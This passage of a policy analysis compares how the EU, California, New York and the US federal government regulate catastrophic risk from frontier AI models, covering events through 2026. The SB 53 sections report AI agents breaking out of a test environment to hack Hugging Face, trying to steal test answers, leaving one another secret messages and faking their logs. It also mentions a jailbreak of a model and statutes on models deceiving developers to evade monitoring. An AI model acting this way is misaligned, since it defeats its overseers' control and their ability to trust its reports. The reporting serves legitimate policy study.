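The EU currently enforces duties on catastrophic risk, while its rules on AI in hiring and lending have yet to apply, so regulators do not always deal with everyday harms first. But this order is weak evidence of lawmakers' priorities, since the amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for supervision, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The duties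 on catastrophic risk do not depend on national authorities, because a single office in Brussels enforces them.

The same amendments show how quickly the EU can react to a visible harm. After a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it took effect on 2 December. That summer's incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems led to no comparable amendment, though they happened after Parliament had voted, and the Act already covered part of that danger.

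### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers (Article 91). If these do not settle whether a provider complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can then require changes and, if necessary, restrict the model or order it off the market (Article 93). Providers can be fined for breaching their duties, withholding information or refusing access to a model (Article 101).

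Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give technical access to their models, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how companies can defend themselves in proceedings (summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, says the Office's earlier approach was very cooperative and its new questions are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests.

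The European Commission sent the information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them in previous months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the developers of the riskiest models had to answer.

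On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to get their "house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk duties had recently moved to 2027 and 2028.

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the information requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission does not appear to have announced an investigation or fine of a developer under the systemic-risk rules since then. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of penalties is only weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to use its powers.

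### Access to Anthropic's Mythos

The Commission did not yet have those powers in spring 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own models, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

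Anthropic and the EU had not yet concluded a deal on access to Mythos when news reports in June described one. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for key organisations. ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) reports that on 1 June the Commission confirmed only productive meetings about "possible future access". The EU still had to set up security safeguards before ENISA could use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

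ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a version 5.1, which the agency still could not access, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). US restrictions on foreign access to Mythos in June may explain part of the delay.

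This access mainly helps Europe defend itself, by letting ENISA use Mythos to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. An evaluation under Article 92 would instead check whether Anthropic has assessed and reduced the model's risks, and the AI Office would set its terms. The episode shows that EU bodies could negotiate access to a restricted model, though slowly, but it does not test the Commission's power to compel access.

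### Who checks the developers

Under the EU's rules, each developer still defines its own risk tiers, chooses most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers have a commercial reason to set a lenient limit on acceptable risk, and two of them can reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test models. But a company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it could excuse a company from outside scrutiny when expertise is scarcest, such as for a new kind of loss-of-control test.

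The Commission answers that it can check for itself. Virkkunen told Parliament in June that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers and sought outside contractors for technical work on AI safety, including evaluating agents. At the same time, an official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

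This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the rules amount to self-regulation, since a company would find it harder to cheat if it had to justify its tests to an authority with access to the model. But it works only if the Office has the capacity to check those tests. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, which seems the best use of a small team. Touzet also warns against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

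The Office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Under the Code, companies have five days to report cybersecurity breaches, so they can publish the news before they report it. If the models have not yet reached the EU market, the company may not have to report at all.

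## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but the largest AI developers have had binding duties on catastrophic risk since 1 January 2026 under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are milder than SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

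### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights against theft and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

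The attorney general could have sued a company whose breach caused death, injury or property damage. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which is $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing.

Supporters of the bill included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the xAI founder Elon Musk. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did many defenders of open weights, who pointed out that a developer cannot switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according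 to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, he considered the bill too broadly written and not appropriately risk-based. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether companies would use a system in a high-risk setting.

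The second argument resembles the one France, Germany and Italy made against model rules in the EU, and it has the same weakness against deliberate misuse. The first argument is better because compute is a poor proxy for danger. But it supports a law that covers more models, and a year later Newsom signed a bill with the same compute threshold. His decisive objection was therefore probably to the duties and penalties.

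### How SB 53 came about

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which introduced an approach called "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical expertise. They disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The disclosures should also help legislators decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

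Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines. The new version kept written safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but left out the shutdown capability, the annual audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill further after industry lobbying.

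Companies reacted more mildly to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and a Meta spokesperson called it a step towards balanced regulation, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

California could pass such a law partly because it required little that was new. Its main duties applied to few companies, most of which had already promised to test for catastrophic risks. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as a way to turn those voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Organised advocates also helped, and a California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. The last two work on AI safety. The absence of a federal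 law also left states room to act, although Congress could still override state laws.

Proximity to developers cannot fully explain these laws, because New York legislated even though most of the leading developers are headquartered in California. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, compares AI safety to national security, where governments plan before an attack.

### The risks and developers that SB 53 covers

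The text of the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
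- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law therefore covers both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. It excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

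The definition covers fewer cyberattacks than it first appears to. If a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid and approves every step, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. The EU's Code of Practice covers such an attack because its test is whether a model enables large-scale hacking by anyone.

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. This total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

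Under SB 53, a start-up with no revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have lighter duties than a large developer. It would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise any tests. The clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so the start-up could apparently ignore its reporting duties without a fine under SB 53, though other laws might apply.

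### Frameworks, internal use and incidents

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, California's version of a frontier safety policy. The framework has to describe how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them;
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- uses outside evaluators;
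- protects unreleased weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

California's law sets no minimum standard for how developers assess or manage catastrophic risks. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), developers only have to say whether and how they do so. Companies must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

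The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It does not have to send the report to a regulator first or wait for permission to release the model.

SB 53 goes further than Chinese or EU law on models that a company uses only in-house. A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. This gives the state a chance to learn about a dangerous model before the public can use it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

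All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals the weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
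- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Only the last kind can give the state warning before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code must report such a theft within five days.

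### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

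SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing this group. An engineer who notices a problem while working on a different product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

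A large developer that breaks its own framework, withholds a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the maximum EU fine would be 3%. Penalties for repeated violations could add up.

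### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted that July. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the bill's maximum penalties at $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She objected in an accompanying memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. They also removed a test that had limited the law to models with more than $100 million in computing costs,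 according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Duty at release | Publish a report | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a report |
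| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A company can largely write one set of documents for both. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* singles out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The final penalty figures come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which adds that private individuals cannot sue under the Act. RAISE has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

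New York's more important difference may be its regulator. The Act creates a frontier AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law and enforce parts of it alongside the attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The office can also write detailed rules. The department has relevant experience because it already supervises banks and insurers and makes them report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services, by contrast, mainly receives reports and has no general power to specify what a good framework contains.

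However, New York also dropped the most demanding parts of its bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) still listed an annual independent audit among the duties, but California's text, on which legislators based the amendments, does not require one.

Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law in 2026, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

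### SB 53's first year

SB 53's incident rules faced their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

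On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about the categories that require an injury or a catastrophe. The category for deception is more debatable, because the agents had tampered with their logs during a test of hacking skills, which was probably not designed to provoke deception. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which officials could dispute. METR's findings came out after Snow testified. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

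Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. This is plausible, since the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the hack. Its audits would have given outsiders regular access, while the METR investigators needed OpenAI's permission, could examine only 18 days, and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

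There is little evidence of compliance. Companies publish their frameworks, but reports on internal use and incidents are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard Snow's testimony, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active. In September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November.

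The reported claims rest on older and more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each of the two defendants for each violation of the competition law. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that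 OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

By then OpenAI had changed its position on SB 53. In August it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development, according to IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026). These requirements address the Hugging Face hack much more directly than SB 53's existing rules. OpenAI also endorsed "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later form the basis for a national standard.

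### Whether disclosure makes anyone safer

Critics object that a company can obey SB 53 without making its models any safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that nobody routinely checks compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Supporters usually reply that publishing a safety commitment makes it enforceable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* acknowledges that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, but expects it to give regulators and courts a standard they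 can evaluate.

The strength of this reply depends on what the company has promised. If a framework commits a company to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test, the attorney general can seek a penalty without waiting for an attack or proving that anyone was misled. If the framework commits the company only to "consider" testing, there is hardly anything to enforce. The law may encourage vague wording, because a company that makes precise promises is easier to sue. It also would not stop a developer from weakening its policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided the developer published its reasons.

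The OpenAI suit strengthens the critics' point about verification. The state's figure of more than 80 incidents came from an investigation that began only after OpenAI disclosed the hack. The suit also suggests that California could pursue some broken safety promises without SB 53. The law's main contribution is to require large developers to make such promises, including for internal use, and to make breaking them unlawful in itself.

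That is more than Chinese law requires on catastrophic risk, but less than the EU's duty to evaluate and reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and want California to build independent evaluation, collect enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Wiener has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

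### Chatbots, deepfakes and discrimination

Most state AI legislation concerns harms more familiar than catastrophic risk. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Another law firm, ZwillGen (2025), describes state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

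California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on the same day as SB 53. Legislators passed it after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 gives the public no comparable right to sue. New York has had its own companion law since November 2025.

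These duties resemble China's 2026 rules for companion chatbots, but California does not require operators to file their chatbots with a regulator and does not ban subversive content, as China does.

California relies partly on labels to regulate synthetic media. SB 942, passed in 2024, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks in their output and offer the public a free tool for detecting them. AB 621 makes it easier for victims of sexual deepfakes to sue companies that knowingly help distribute the material. Federal courts have struck down the state's restrictions on election deepfakes.

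States have mostly addressed AI discrimination by extending existing civil rights law. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. California's regulations similarly apply its employment law to automated hiring tools, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

Newsom has also rejected strict rules on these everyday harms. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or other specified dangers. He feared that the bill would amount to a complete ban for minors, and signed the milder SB 243 instead. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) records more vetoes at the end of the next legislative session in September 2026. Newsom probably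 vetoed SB 1047 less because he doubted the risk of catastrophe than because he was generally reluctant to keep AI products off the market, since he also vetoed AB 1064, which addressed real harms to children.

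## The US federal government's changing course, 2023 to 2026

Between October 2023 and June 2026, the US government made AI developers report their safety tests, dropped that requirement, set out to overturn state AI laws, and then used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable models. A national safety culture does not change that quickly, so it cannot explain these changes, though it might explain what stayed constant. Neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump required developers in general to get approval before releasing a model, and Congress passed no law on catastrophic AI risk under either president.

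### The 2023 reporting duty and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and can use only powers the president already has. Biden based the order's reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

The order applied this duty to "dual-use foundation models", defined partly as models that might make it much easier for non-experts to develop CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Companies training or planning to train one had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, the duty began at 10²⁶ FLOP, or at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences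 such as genomes. The lower threshold addressed the small, specialised models that Governor Newsom later mentioned in his veto of SB 1047.

A company could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway. The general threshold was also high for its time. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Grok-3, apparently the first model to pass the threshold, came out the following month. The reporting duty may therefore have produced few reports, although it also covered planned training runs.

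Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Much of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, so the repeal is weak evidence that Republicans objected to the provisions on weapons and human control, but Trump did not replace the reporting duty.

The government kept its AI testing centre but renamed it. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It has had little money for this work. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework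 FAQ* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million, less than a sixth of the training cost at which SB 1047 would have covered a single model.

Federal policy was firmer on content. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. In July Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, a form of content control limited to government purchases. In 2025 the federal government therefore had binding rules on some AI output but none on model capabilities, as one would expect if politicians regulate the harms that already worry them.

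### The order against state AI laws

The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, normally requires an act of Congress. House Republicans included a ten-year block on state AI rules in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order with the same general aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also put some of the states' broadband funding at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

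Trump argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and slow the country down against China. That is a fair argument for a national law. But the order asked officials to propose one that would leave state child-safety laws in place, and it made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. A few months before it took up Mythos, the administration was more willing to let states protect children from chatbots than to let them ask developers about biological weapons.

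### Mythos and the order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find highly complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them. This greatly shortens the time needed to prepare a cyberattack. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

This probably persuaded officials more than earlier warnings had because they could check it. An engineer can confirm a reported flaw within hours, while testing whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen takes a long and expensive study. Many of the vulnerable systems also belong to the government. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) justifies the June order with a description that closely fits Mythos: models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits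 and carry out complex operations with little human input.

Trump was due to sign a stronger, broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. If a few calls could change the order, it makes little sense to treat its text as an expression of national attitudes.

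Section 3 of the final order sets up a procedure for new models:

1. Within 60 days, by 1 August, federal agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the leading role.
2. The agencies set a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
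3. Developers may submit their models for review.
4. The government asks the developer of a covered model for access up to 30 days before wider release.

The section also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026), and a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

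The government has good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train for it and attackers could learn what the government considers dangerous. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a nerve agent.

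Several law firms think developers will find it hard to refuse. The subtitle of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says taking part may become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider building the 30 days into their release schedules, and adds that the framework could become the foundation for more substantial oversight. The firms' view is plausible, because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on companies in other ways. But that pressure works best on companies that want good relations with Washington, which are also the most likely to cooperate without it.

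Biden's 2023 order required companies to give the government their own test results. Trump's new order could give officials better information because government experts may test the models themselves, but its legal basis is weaker because companies can refuse the testing.

The rest of the order is mostly about defence. It creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities, includes help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and directs officials to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. These measures make targets harder to attack but place no requirements on developers.

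### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the controls reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the administration. The report described a jailbreak of Mythos 5, a way around the model's safeguards, that threatened national security. The White House worried that China could get access.

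Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company transfers sensitive technology to foreigners. The law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The directive was similarly broad, requiring Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

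CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic, which objected to the directive, disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days.

The directive did not legally contradict the order of 2 June, because that order's licensing clause limits only what its section 3 authorises, and Commerce acted under a separate power. But a company that had just read that it would need no licence lost the use of its two best models overnight. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

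The Biden administration had issued a more predictable control in January 2025, a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule set this threshold in advance and applied it to every company. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, and 13 months later it applied a stricter control to two named products.

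### Whether the power to halt a model amounts to a regime

The directive shows that the federal government can act fast, and it is evidence against the view that the United States leaves AI developers alone. Within a day, officials had got two frontier models withdrawn, which neither the EU nor California had ever done. The EU's AI Office could not yet order a model off the market, and SB 53 gives California no such power.

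But the directive created no general duties. Officials did not publish a list of capabilities that would lead to such an order, and developers did not have to test for any before release. The government learned of the problem from another company. A regulatory regime would have given Anthropic a standard to meet and someone to show the evidence to, and would have held OpenAI and Google to the same standard.

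Export control is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Under the directive, an American who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it, and Americans also commit terrorism. If a model copies itself off its developer's servers, the nationality of its authorised users hardly matters. Export rules generally do not apply to technology that is already public, so they are weakest against models whose weights have been published.

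The power affected Anthropic's internal use only as a side effect, because it cut off the company's foreign staff. A laboratory with only American employees could have carried on as before.

Amazon's report appears to have led to the shutdown of both models. This may also make companies slower to tell officials about flaws in their own or a partner's products, and quicker to tell them about a rival's. Laws on incident reporting usually try to avoid this problem, for instance by making reports confidential or by not treating them as an admission of fault.

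On balance, this was an emergency power that the federal government used once, without published criteria. It would be a valuable part of a catastrophic-risk regime, since rules have little effect if nobody can stop a dangerous release, but the government had not built the other parts.

### The FRONTIER Act

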